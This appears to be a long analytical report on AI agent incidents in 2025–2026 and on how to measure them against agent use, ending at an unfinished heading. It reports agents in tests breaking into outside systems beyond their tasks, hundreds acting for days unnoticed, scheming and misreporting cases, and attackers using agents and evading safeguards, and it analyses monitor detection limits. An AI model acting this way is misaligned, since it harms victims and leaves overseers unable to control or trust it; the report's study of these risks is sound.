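Cutting off internet access blocks the route the agents used, provided the barrier holds. The halt system is less relevant to these incidents, because a faster switch would not have changed either outcome. On 27 June, staff saw the agents' activity and decided not to stop it, and in the Medicare case nobody gave an order because nobody knew about the activity. OpenAI would also have needed monitoring that recognised what the agents were doing, and staff who understood that a message board full of agents was an emergency.

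Anthropic has tightened its monitoring and set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

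### What this does to the argument from adoption

These harms did not depend on customers adopting agents. Services Australia, Hugging Face and the companies in Anthropic's cases were not testing the agents that broke into their systems. A forecaster in early June who knew exactly how every business used agents would have had almost no basis for predicting when an agent would enter a government's computers. Customer demand probably influences how intensively developers train their agents, but that link is far too weak to predict when an intrusion will happen.

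AI as Normal Technology distinguishes between developing AI and deploying it. That distinction worked better when development meant adjusting a model on a company's own computers. For the timing of risks, a training run whose agents can reach the internet already counts as a deployment, because somebody has given an agent tools, access and too little supervision. The activity that mattered in the formula for expected incidents was the developers' own, and there was a lot of it, since OpenAI had to review billions of runs.

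There are two good reasons not to conclude too much from this. Many of the agents had been told to hack something, with their safeguards off, so it isn't surprising that some hacked the wrong target. The recorded harm was also limited. The worst of it was stolen credentials, some private data and code, and deleted records at one company. Nobody has reported an injury, a long outage or a leak of patient records. If a risk is live only when harm can occur at a rate that matters, a sceptic could say these cases are still below the threshold.

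The first reason doesn't apply to the Medicare case, which began with a question about medical spending. The second is true of the damage, but the damage was small largely because the agents were looking for statistics and test answers. They mostly stopped when they found them or ran out of time. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents acted for days without the people responsible knowing, which is a loss of oversight. So small accidents of this kind had happened by January and a serious loss of oversight by July, both inside AI companies, but there is still no evidence of a catastrophic version.

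Customer adoption is still the right measure to track for harms that need many ordinary users. To predict the break-ins of 2026, a forecaster would have needed to know how many training and test runs could reach the internet, and how many of those anyone was monitoring. In July, Anthropic believed it had searched every cyber test that might have been online, but it found more such tests in August.

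## Do malicious actors adopt agents faster than legitimate organisations?

Nobody told the agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face to do so, but by the autumn of 2026 British and American security agencies were warning about people who deliberately used agents to break into systems. Criminals and spies don't need a compliance department's approval, so one would expect them to adopt agents sooner than companies do. Some have, but this is harder to show than the warnings suggest.

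### What a failed attempt costs

A company that hands a task to an agent has to pay for the agent's mistakes. An attacker mostly doesn't, because the mistakes happen on somebody else's computers. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s. A success is worth v to the user, and a failure does the user damage d. Using the agent pays when

s × v − (1 − s) × d > c

A hypothetical company has an agent that can do a job worth $50. Each attempt costs $1 in computing and each failure costs $500 to fix, so the agent must succeed about 91% of the time to be worth using. A hypothetical criminal spends $5 per attempt, earns $5,000 from each success and loses nothing more from a failure. The criminal profits on average at any success rate above 0.1%, and can use the same agent on thousands of targets.

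Other obstacles also slow criminals' adoption of agents. AI developers ban their accounts, and many criminals lack the skill to build a system around a model. A gang that already makes money from stolen passwords has little reason to learn a new method. Criminals also have reason to distrust a hacking tool that a stranger gives away, since it may steal from them, as malicious OpenClaw skills stole from hobbyists.

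How much these obstacles matter depends on the attacker. A state espionage group has money and skilled staff, but one clumsy attempt can alert a target it has spent months preparing to enter. Organised criminals care more about volume and can usually move on to the next victim if an attack fails. Amateurs gain the most from a tool that supplies the skill they lack, but they are also the least able to build one.

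### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group deceived Claude about the work's purpose and used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude Code was first released that February, so the group needed at most seven months to build an attack system around it.

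Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of an intrusion. People chose the targets and approved the most important moves, such as what data to take, so they made most of the decisions that determined who got hurt. The percentage depends on what one counts. Measured by time, people did only about 3 to 5% of the work in two of Anthropic's examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes.

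AI CERTs noted that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that outsiders could compare with their own records. It could see only what passed through Claude. It also had a commercial interest, since the same document recommends AI to defenders.

On the other hand, Anthropic disclosed facts that make its product look bad. Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's account is probably right in outline, and later cases resemble it, although Anthropic also reported many of those.

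### What developers saw in 2026

The closest thing to a measure of uptake comes from accounts that Anthropic has banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four-fifths had misused Claude Code, an AI agent.

Most of these attackers used Claude to write software. About 69% used it to help build attack tools, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The most common techniques hardly changed over the year. This is the best evidence that uptake has been slow in the sense that matters here, because most of these attackers used AI to prepare break-ins and carried out the later stages themselves.

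A minority was moving faster. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which probably favours the busier ones.

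Technical skill was a weak guide to risk, correlating at only 0.28 with the rest of the score. The group behind the 2025 campaign received the maximum score of 100, yet it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another.

By September, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents reworked its malware whenever security products began to detect it, and people stepped in mainly to refine the process.

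In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all of the work. CyberScoop highlighted a case in which Chinese undergraduates were running what it called an "exploit foundry".

Anthropic warns that these cases aren't typical misuse. They show how far the boldest attackers had got by August, but not how many others were doing the same. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. So the other attackers either could not get useful work out of those models or did not need them.

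### Influence campaigns

Propagandists have also adopted AI, but there is less evidence that they have adopted agents. On 8 October, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

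The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention. In both campaigns, the most effective parts relied on an institution or outlet that readers might trust, which an agent can't easily create by posting more. A forecaster who counted these campaigns as adoption of agents would be confusing a chatbot that drafts text with a system that acts.

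### The rise in autumn 2026

In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free program that uses agents to carry out the stages of a break-in. Its stated use was penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points. Attackers were abusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

In its first alert about ARTEX, issued on 13 November and reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that malicious use had begun by August. People with minimal technical expertise could use ARTEX to attack several targets at once, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers who used it against South Korean financial institutions took personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

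The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, but by then other people had copies and a paid version was available. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 control panels exposed to the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) had found only 1,465 in Censys data in early November. The larger figure counts internet addresses seen over nearly six months, and one installation can change address several times, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

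Researchers and professional testers also run ARTEX, so neither figure counts only criminals. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies sat alongside other malicious tools, which would be about 150 of the installations in Lake's count. Careful attackers hide their control panels, so the true number could be much higher.

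Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency named ARTEX as the main program attracting attention and listed five others. Attackers were combining these programs with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but that the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed.

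*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. In an attack on a health-care organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and gave the agent only basic instructions, and the agent found a way in after 90 minutes.

Three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was uncovering flaws much faster but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The article and the announcement could both be true if AI-assisted attacks replaced some older ones without raising the total by much, or if investigators took about two months to recognise a rise that began in September. In the second case, the observation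 date again came well after the deployment date.

Japan's figures are the most dramatic. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, or roughly eight times the spring rate. AI is suspected of playing a part in many of the breaches, but the figures don't show how many. One break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports, so attacks may have risen less than reports did.

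On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to agent-driven attacks in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the term a Trump administration order requires agencies to use for AI.) The FBI did not name any victims or give the number of incidents. Earlier that week, the US cyber-defence agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

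These reports make a real increase very likely, because they come from agencies and companies that see different victims, but its size is unknown. Some people may also have blamed attackers for problems they didn't cause. The FBI's November alert came out during the run of outages at American banks, airports and agencies, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to the tool.

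### Comparing like with like

In January 2024, the NCSC wrote that all types of attacker were already using AI to some degree. That included people who used a chatbot to improve a fraudulent email. If those criminals count as adopters, so does every office worker who has asked ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph, and both sides adopted AI long ago. For judging when risks will arrive, a more useful definition is that any person or group, malicious or legitimate, has adopted agents when it lets agents take actions in its real work.

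| Measure | Legitimate users | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Share using agents | 59% of respondents in Stack Overflow's April survey | Unknown, though 80% of 832 banned accounts had misused Claude Code |
| Time from release to real use | About two months for OpenClaw's hobbyists, usually longer for companies | Weeks for ARTEX |
| Freedom given to agents | At most 37% let them run unattended more than rarely | 80 to 90% of tactical work in the 2025 campaign |

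The top row's figures are not comparable rates of agent use among criminals and professionals. The 80% comes from 832 accounts whose owners were all already using Claude, while the 59% comes from a Stack Overflow survey that included people who used no AI. Nobody knows how many criminals use no AI. The bottom row is no fairer, because it compares one exceptional campaign with a broad survey.

The time from release to use is a better comparison, and by that measure criminals do seem faster than companies, though not faster than enthusiasts. Censys counted exposed installations of OpenClaw and ARTEX within about four months of each tool's first release and found nearly 15 times as many of OpenClaw. This doesn't prove that hobbyists are quicker, because far more people want a personal assistant like OpenClaw than want to break into a bank, and attackers hide better. But nothing in the counts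 suggests that criminals are better at adopting agents than other individuals who can act without anyone's approval.

Differences in detection also skew the published cases. Suppose 100 skilled and 100 clumsy attackers use agents, and developers catch 10% of the skilled ones and 60% of the clumsy ones. The published cases would cover 10 skilled attackers and 60 clumsy ones, and readers would conclude that most attackers are amateurs. If developers caught 50% more attackers the next year, the number of cases would rise from 70 to 105 even with no new attackers.

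Some of the people in the published cases were very careless. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's September report, for example, left a server address and several passwords exposed. Skilled groups can divide their work among several companies' models so that no developer sees the whole attack. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite a compromise of Mexican government systems and water utilities, discovered in February, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no record with any developer.

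Victims' reports have different faults. Current attack programs are noisy enough on a network for defenders to spot them fairly easily, so investigators will find a larger share of these attacks than of quiet ones. Investigators may also attribute a fast attack to an agent when it came from an ordinary script. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the size of the threat, and the autumn's warnings have done little to change that.

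### How long before anyone can download the same ability?

A developer can ban an attacker's account or use a classifier to screen requests to a model. Neither works with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. The delay between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it therefore indicates roughly by when attackers will have an ability that nobody can withdraw.

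In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cyber-security at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch's figure is the better guide to break-ins because a model can catch up on general tests and still be worse at hacking.

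Suppose a closed model released in January can find a kind of flaw that earlier models missed. If downloadable models lag closed ones by six and a half months, attackers could use one to find the same flaws by mid-July. A company that needs three months to find and repair its flaws would finish in April, provided it could use the closed model and started at once. A hospital that needs two years to replace an old system would be exposed for almost a year and a half.

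A real example of this may come soon. On 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the UK AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If Epoch's lag holds, an open-weight model would match those models in about June or July 2027, counting from that date. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had already warned that the timeline for AI to transform cyber-security was "not years, it is months".

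Attackers don't always have to wait for open-weight models, because illegal resellers offer access to closed ones. One attacker in Anthropic's September report used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. The developer's safeguards still apply to such access, and the developer can cut it off. On the other hand, running a large open-weight model requires expensive chips, and doing well on a benchmark is easier than breaking into a company that is actively defending itself. The wait could therefore be shorter or longer than the estimated six to seven months.

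For many attacks, the waiting period has already ended. Johnson reports that Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a hacker conference in November that many attackers were succeeding with older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Those models and the neglected weaknesses that attackers exploited both existed before the autumn. What was new was ARTEX, a free and convenient program that brought them together. The rise in attacks came about two months after its release, so in this case the release would have predicted the date better than the lag between models.

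### Can defenders' agents cancel out the rise?

Defenders use agents too, and they have made progress in finding flaws. In 2025, curl, which is widely used free software, was flooded with AI-written reports of bugs that did not exist. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that by 2026 it was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

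A fix protects only the organisations that install it. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw in the autumn, which is encouraging for well-run organisations but much less so for those that have put off basic maintenance for years. The former US official Rob Joyce compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the dry brush. Even if he is right about the long run, a small hospital could be badly harmed before then.

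The NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders also can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason, which follows from the formula for the cost of failure, is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another one, but a hospital whose agent wrongly disconnects a server has disrupted its own systems, as an attacker would. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

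Even so, the FBI now urges organisations to automate their first response to an attack, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and to have staff review it afterwards. In the same notice, it tells them to require human validation before any AI tool that reads outside material makes a payment or changes records. The two recommendations are compatible because restoring a password is easier than recovering a payment. But a company that automates more of its defences to keep up with attackers has less oversight of its own systems. An increase in misuse can therefore cause organisations that would otherwise have automated slowly to lose oversight sooner.

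The attacks increased while defenders were already using AI heavily to find and fix flaws, so defenders' agents have not offset the rise so far.

### Which attackers are ahead

According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian malware that queried a language model during attacks in June 2025. The campaign against 30 organisations came to light three months later. State groups were therefore using agents for serious work at about the same time as keen software developers, and before most companies. They have kept people in charge of important decisions, which makes sense for spies who need to stay hidden. Public cases probably undercount state groups more than they undercount anyone else.

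The case that malicious actors adopt agents faster than legitimate organisations is strongest for organised criminals. They profit from volume, and in some of the ShinyHunters break-ins they handed agents more of the work than most companies would allow. But this applies only to some gangs. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, using AI inside a victim's network was still rare in March 2026, and gangs that do well with older methods may not change for some time.

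Amateurs were probably the slowest to adopt agents until 2026, because using an agent to break in required skill they lacked. ARTEX removed much of that obstacle in a few weeks, and its developer could not restore it by deleting the original. How soon amateurs gain the next ability will depend on when an open-weight model has it and when somebody packages it for them. Each amateur is likely to do less damage than a spy service, but there are many more potential amateur attackers, and they tend to find organisations that have neglected basic security.

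## How can incidents be measured against the amount of agent use?

The security agencies reported a rise in attacks in their autumn 2026 warnings but didn't say how much agent use had grown. Incidents can become more common because each use has become more dangerous or because there is more use. If use grows tenfold while the chance of an incident per use halves, incidents still rise fivefold. Most people following the news would conclude that agents were getting worse, even though each use was safer. The total number of incidents still matters to anyone who has to repair the damage, but it can't show whether a model or a safeguard is improving.

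Incidents can be measured against agent use by calculating an incident rate, the number of incidents divided by exposure, where exposure is the amount of agent activity in which an incident could have occurred. Press reports rarely give the exposure. For example, Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total.

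Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to compare incidents with use in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring agents. They built an index of incidents from media reports, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of banned accounts and harmful content. They built an index of usage from user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio still fell steeply when they left out any single data series.

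This is reasonable evidence that the use of AI has grown faster than reported trouble. But most of the data concern chatbots rather than agents, and a banned account often represents harm the company prevented. The rate of trouble also fell much less when the figures for trouble and use came from the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues think better detection may be hiding a larger improvement. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which a falling rate would not show.

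### Choosing what to divide by

For agents, the exposure could be sessions, tool calls, hours of running time or irreversible actions. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents in one year and 400 in the next:

| Unit of exposure | First year | Second year | Incident rate, first year | Incident rate, second year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sessions | 1 million | 2 million | 100 per million | 200 per million |
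| Tool calls | 10 million | 80 million | 10 per million | 5 per million |
| Agent-hours | 100,000 | 600,000 | 1 per thousand | 0.67 per thousand |
| Irreversible actions | 80,000 | 160,000 | 1.25 per thousand | 2.5 per thousand |

The incident rate per session doubled while the rate per tool call halved. Both are true because the average session grew from 10 tool calls to 40. Each step became safer, but people handed over so many more steps at a time that a session became more likely to go wrong. The company could therefore accurately advertise the drop per tool call, while a critic could just as accurately cite the rise per session.

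Each unit of agent use has a weakness. Sessions are hard to compare because one can last 45 seconds and another all night. An agent makes more tool calls when it reads more files before acting, which lowers the incident rate per call without preventing any harm. Agent-hours depend on speed, so a model that does the same work in half the time, with the same number of incidents, will appear twice as dangerous per hour. Irreversible actions are the most closely tied to permanent damage, but somebody has to decide which actions qualify, and counting only those would leave out a leak that began with an agent reading a file.

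A customer deciding whether to start a task needs the rate per session, ideally for tasks of similar length. An engineer comparing two models needs the rate per step on the same work. A forecaster can use any unit if they can also predict how fast use measured in that unit will grow, since the expected number of incidents is the rate multiplied by future use, measured in the same unit. Multiplying the second year's rate per tool call by a forecast of sessions would give a number forty times too small.

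### Ten runs out of 122

Tests have an advantage over public reports because the testers know how many runs there were. In the UK test of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The usual 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in a small sample, is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

That interval applies only to conditions like those of AISI's test, which gave an agent a hacking task on the open internet with the developer's filters off. Few customers do this. If one ordinary session in a million resembled the test, the 8.2% would imply about eight cases per 100 million sessions, and if one in a thousand did, about 8,000. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

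Even within the test, the 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35, about 3%, and the other five models misbehaved in none of their 44. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, it might have reported 26 bad runs instead of ten, even though the models themselves would have been the same.

The interval is also too narrow, because the calculation is valid only if runs don't affect each other, but some agents reused an earlier agent's accounts. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the test contained less independent evidence than a reader would infer from "10 of 122".

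### What a count of zero can prove

OpenAI's figures from March 2026 have the opposite problem, with many runs and no severe events. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its agents' internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

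As with the prompt-injection tests, zero events do not imply a rate of zero. The 95% upper bound is the probability p at which n independent runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no severe event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the monitors detect only a share d of severe events, a run produces a detected event with probability p × d, and the bound becomes

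p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If n is ten million, the low end of "tens of millions", and OpenAI detects every severe event (d = 1), the true rate is probably below 3 in 10 million, or about one run in 3.3 million. If it detects one in ten (d = 0.1), the bound rises to 3 in a million, or about one run in 330,000, so around 30 severe events could have happened in those ten million runs without OpenAI detecting any.

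OpenAI provides some evidence about d, the share of events detected. It says its monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This suggests that the monitor is good at detecting behaviour a person would notice, but it is much weaker evidence about well-hidden behaviour, which both the employees and the monitor could miss. If d were one in a thousand, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. Monitoring ten times as many runs would lower that bound no more than detecting ten times as large a share of events.

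The moderate alerts give a rate of at most one in 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, so the true rate of incidents is lower if OpenAI caught nearly all of them, but the published figures don't show how much lower. One in 10,000 is about 800 times lower than the rate in AISI's test, but the tasks, safeguards and definitions of an incident were all different, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave 800 times better.

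A bound also applies only to the kind of run it was measured on. Four months after OpenAI published these figures, its agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. The earlier count of zero covered agents writing code for OpenAI's staff, so it could not have ruled out such an attack.

### Who collects the incidents

Outsiders rarely know the number of agent runs, and they also have trouble counting incidents. Most start with the AI Incident Database, whose editors add events from media reports and public submissions. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), 37% more than the 108 in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* covering November to January (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November, its numbering had reached 1828, 210 entries past the end of the May–July batch.

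Atherton, who compiles these roundups, warns against treating their clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. At least 13 of the 148 entries concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Only 11 were in the agents and cyber-security group, and not all of those were failures by agents. One was a court petition in Brazil that contained hidden instructions for the court's AI system. Several agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off, so a reader who used this batch to judge how dangerous that July was would have missed the most important events.

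The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, which software gathers from the news and labels. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, but the label is used broadly. Entries for 2 December include Elon Musk warning of human extinction and the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. An increase in such entries may only mean that politicians are talking about AI more. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but that share depends on what else journalists are writing about.

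Two collections counted the same events differently. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system seemed to act against its user's wishes or conceal what it was doing. They found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The OECD's monitor recorded their study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

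Their study is the most serious attempt to find agent misbehaviour that never reaches the news. They collected 3.4 million posts, used one language model to discard the obviously irrelevant ones, and had Claude Opus 4.6 score the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. An incident had to score at least 5, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. Only one reached 8, in which an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code.

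Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts about this kind of behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. This helps to rule out the simplest explanation, that people were just talking about the subject more. But the number of posts measures attention, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figure for agent use. If use grew more than 4.9-fold, incidents per unit of use fell. That is quite possible, since the period included the OpenClaw craze, whose enthusiasts like to post about their agents. The true number of incidents was almost certainly higher than the 698 counted, because most people who see an agent misbehave don't post about it and many employees aren't allowed to.

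### How disclosure distorts the picture

Companies that look hardest for incidents and publish the most about them can appear the most dangerous. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that METR took from public sources, 21 came from documents Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that published nothing would have added none to those 24. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

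*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 publicly disclosed cases. Among those in which a generative AI system had acted, real harm occurred in 54% of cases with fully autonomous systems and 8% of cases where a person had to approve actions. These figures alone do not show that autonomy makes harm about seven times as likely.

How the cases became public may explain this. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually demonstrate it without hurting anyone. Of the 285 demonstrations and reported flaws in the whole collection, only five involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 accidents and real attacks. Two of the cases with human approval were accidents or real attacks, compared with 33 of those with full autonomy. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate any failure rate or effect of autonomy.

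Public incident reports also usually lack the agent's activity logs and details of its tools, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Without those, an analyst can't tell whether an accident happened in a supervised or unsupervised session, and so can't match it to the right amount of use. The two kinds of session may have very different accident rates.

Late discovery makes incident counts too low, especially for the most recent months. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, so any count made in June would have missed it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that figures for past years keep changing too. Statisticians can partly correct for this with "nowcasting". If 40% of a month's incidents have usually been reported by the end of that month, 20 reports suggest a true total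 of about 50. That estimate will be too low if a new kind of incident takes longer to notice than the old ones did.

### What worked for aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation has solved much of the problem of measuring incidents against use. Regulators report airline accidents per departure rather than per mile because most accidents happen near take-off or landing. A ten-hour flight is therefore far less than ten times as dangerous as a one-hour flight. The rate is reliable because airlines log every flight, countries largely share a definition of an accident, and airliner crashes are almost impossible to hide.

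Aviation also has a separate system for near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers send voluntary reports to NASA, which merges those about the same event. These reports are useful for showing what went wrong, but Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that they can't be used to estimate how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common.

The record for driverless cars is more mixed. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare three sources of evidence in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. For years, companies testing in California reported their mileage and their "disengagements", the times the car stopped driving itself. Journalists and investors could use these reports to rank the companies, but the companies tested different vehicles on different roads, so a low disengagement rate could simply reflect easier roads. Federal crash reports cover actual accidents,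 but they lack mileage and sometimes include the same crash more than once. The strongest evidence comes from studies such as one that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver against a benchmark for human drivers.

Even the Waymo study covered too few miles to compare rates of fatal crashes. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse. The study also depended on Waymo's own mileage data, which made the comparison possible but left outsiders relying on a company with an interest in the result.

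Driverless cars offer a rare check on media-based incident counts, because California requires companies to report every test collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's reports with the media-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22. The two counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect), and media-reported incidents took an average of 170 days to appear. The press will probably do worse at tracking incidents that happen out of public view, such as an agent deleting files inside a company.

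Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven. The raw count was flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the rate per million miles seemed to decline. They attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. The decline was not statistically significant, though, so the evidence for improving safety is weak.

Agents lack several of the conditions that made these rates possible. A departure or a mile is roughly comparable across companies, but one tool call might read a calendar while another deletes a database. A fair comparison would need similar tasks, permissions and supervision, just as the Waymo study needed similar roads. It would also need the same organisation to report both incidents and exposure, as California's rules require for cars.

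### Do near misses predict disasters?

Near misses help predict a disaster when they share its cause. In 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines. The crash helped lead to NASA's reporting system.

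Minor events sometimes have different causes from major ones. BP's refinery in Texas City had an improving record on minor injuries before an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. The precautions that prevent slips and falls do little to stop a tower full of fuel from overflowing. Managers who watched the injury rate were tracking minor accidents, which was the wrong measure for predicting an explosion.

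Some minor incidents with agents are likely to be good predictors of serious harm, and others poor ones. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent with a spreadsheet task tried to break through the same package service that other agents used to reach the internet in July. That near miss was especially useful, and would have mattered even as a single case. But a rise in agents falsely claiming to have finished work would be weak evidence of whether one will attack a power grid. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their incidents to near misses in aviation, but the comparison holds only for harms that the behaviours in those incidents could lead to.

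### Turning a rate into an early warning

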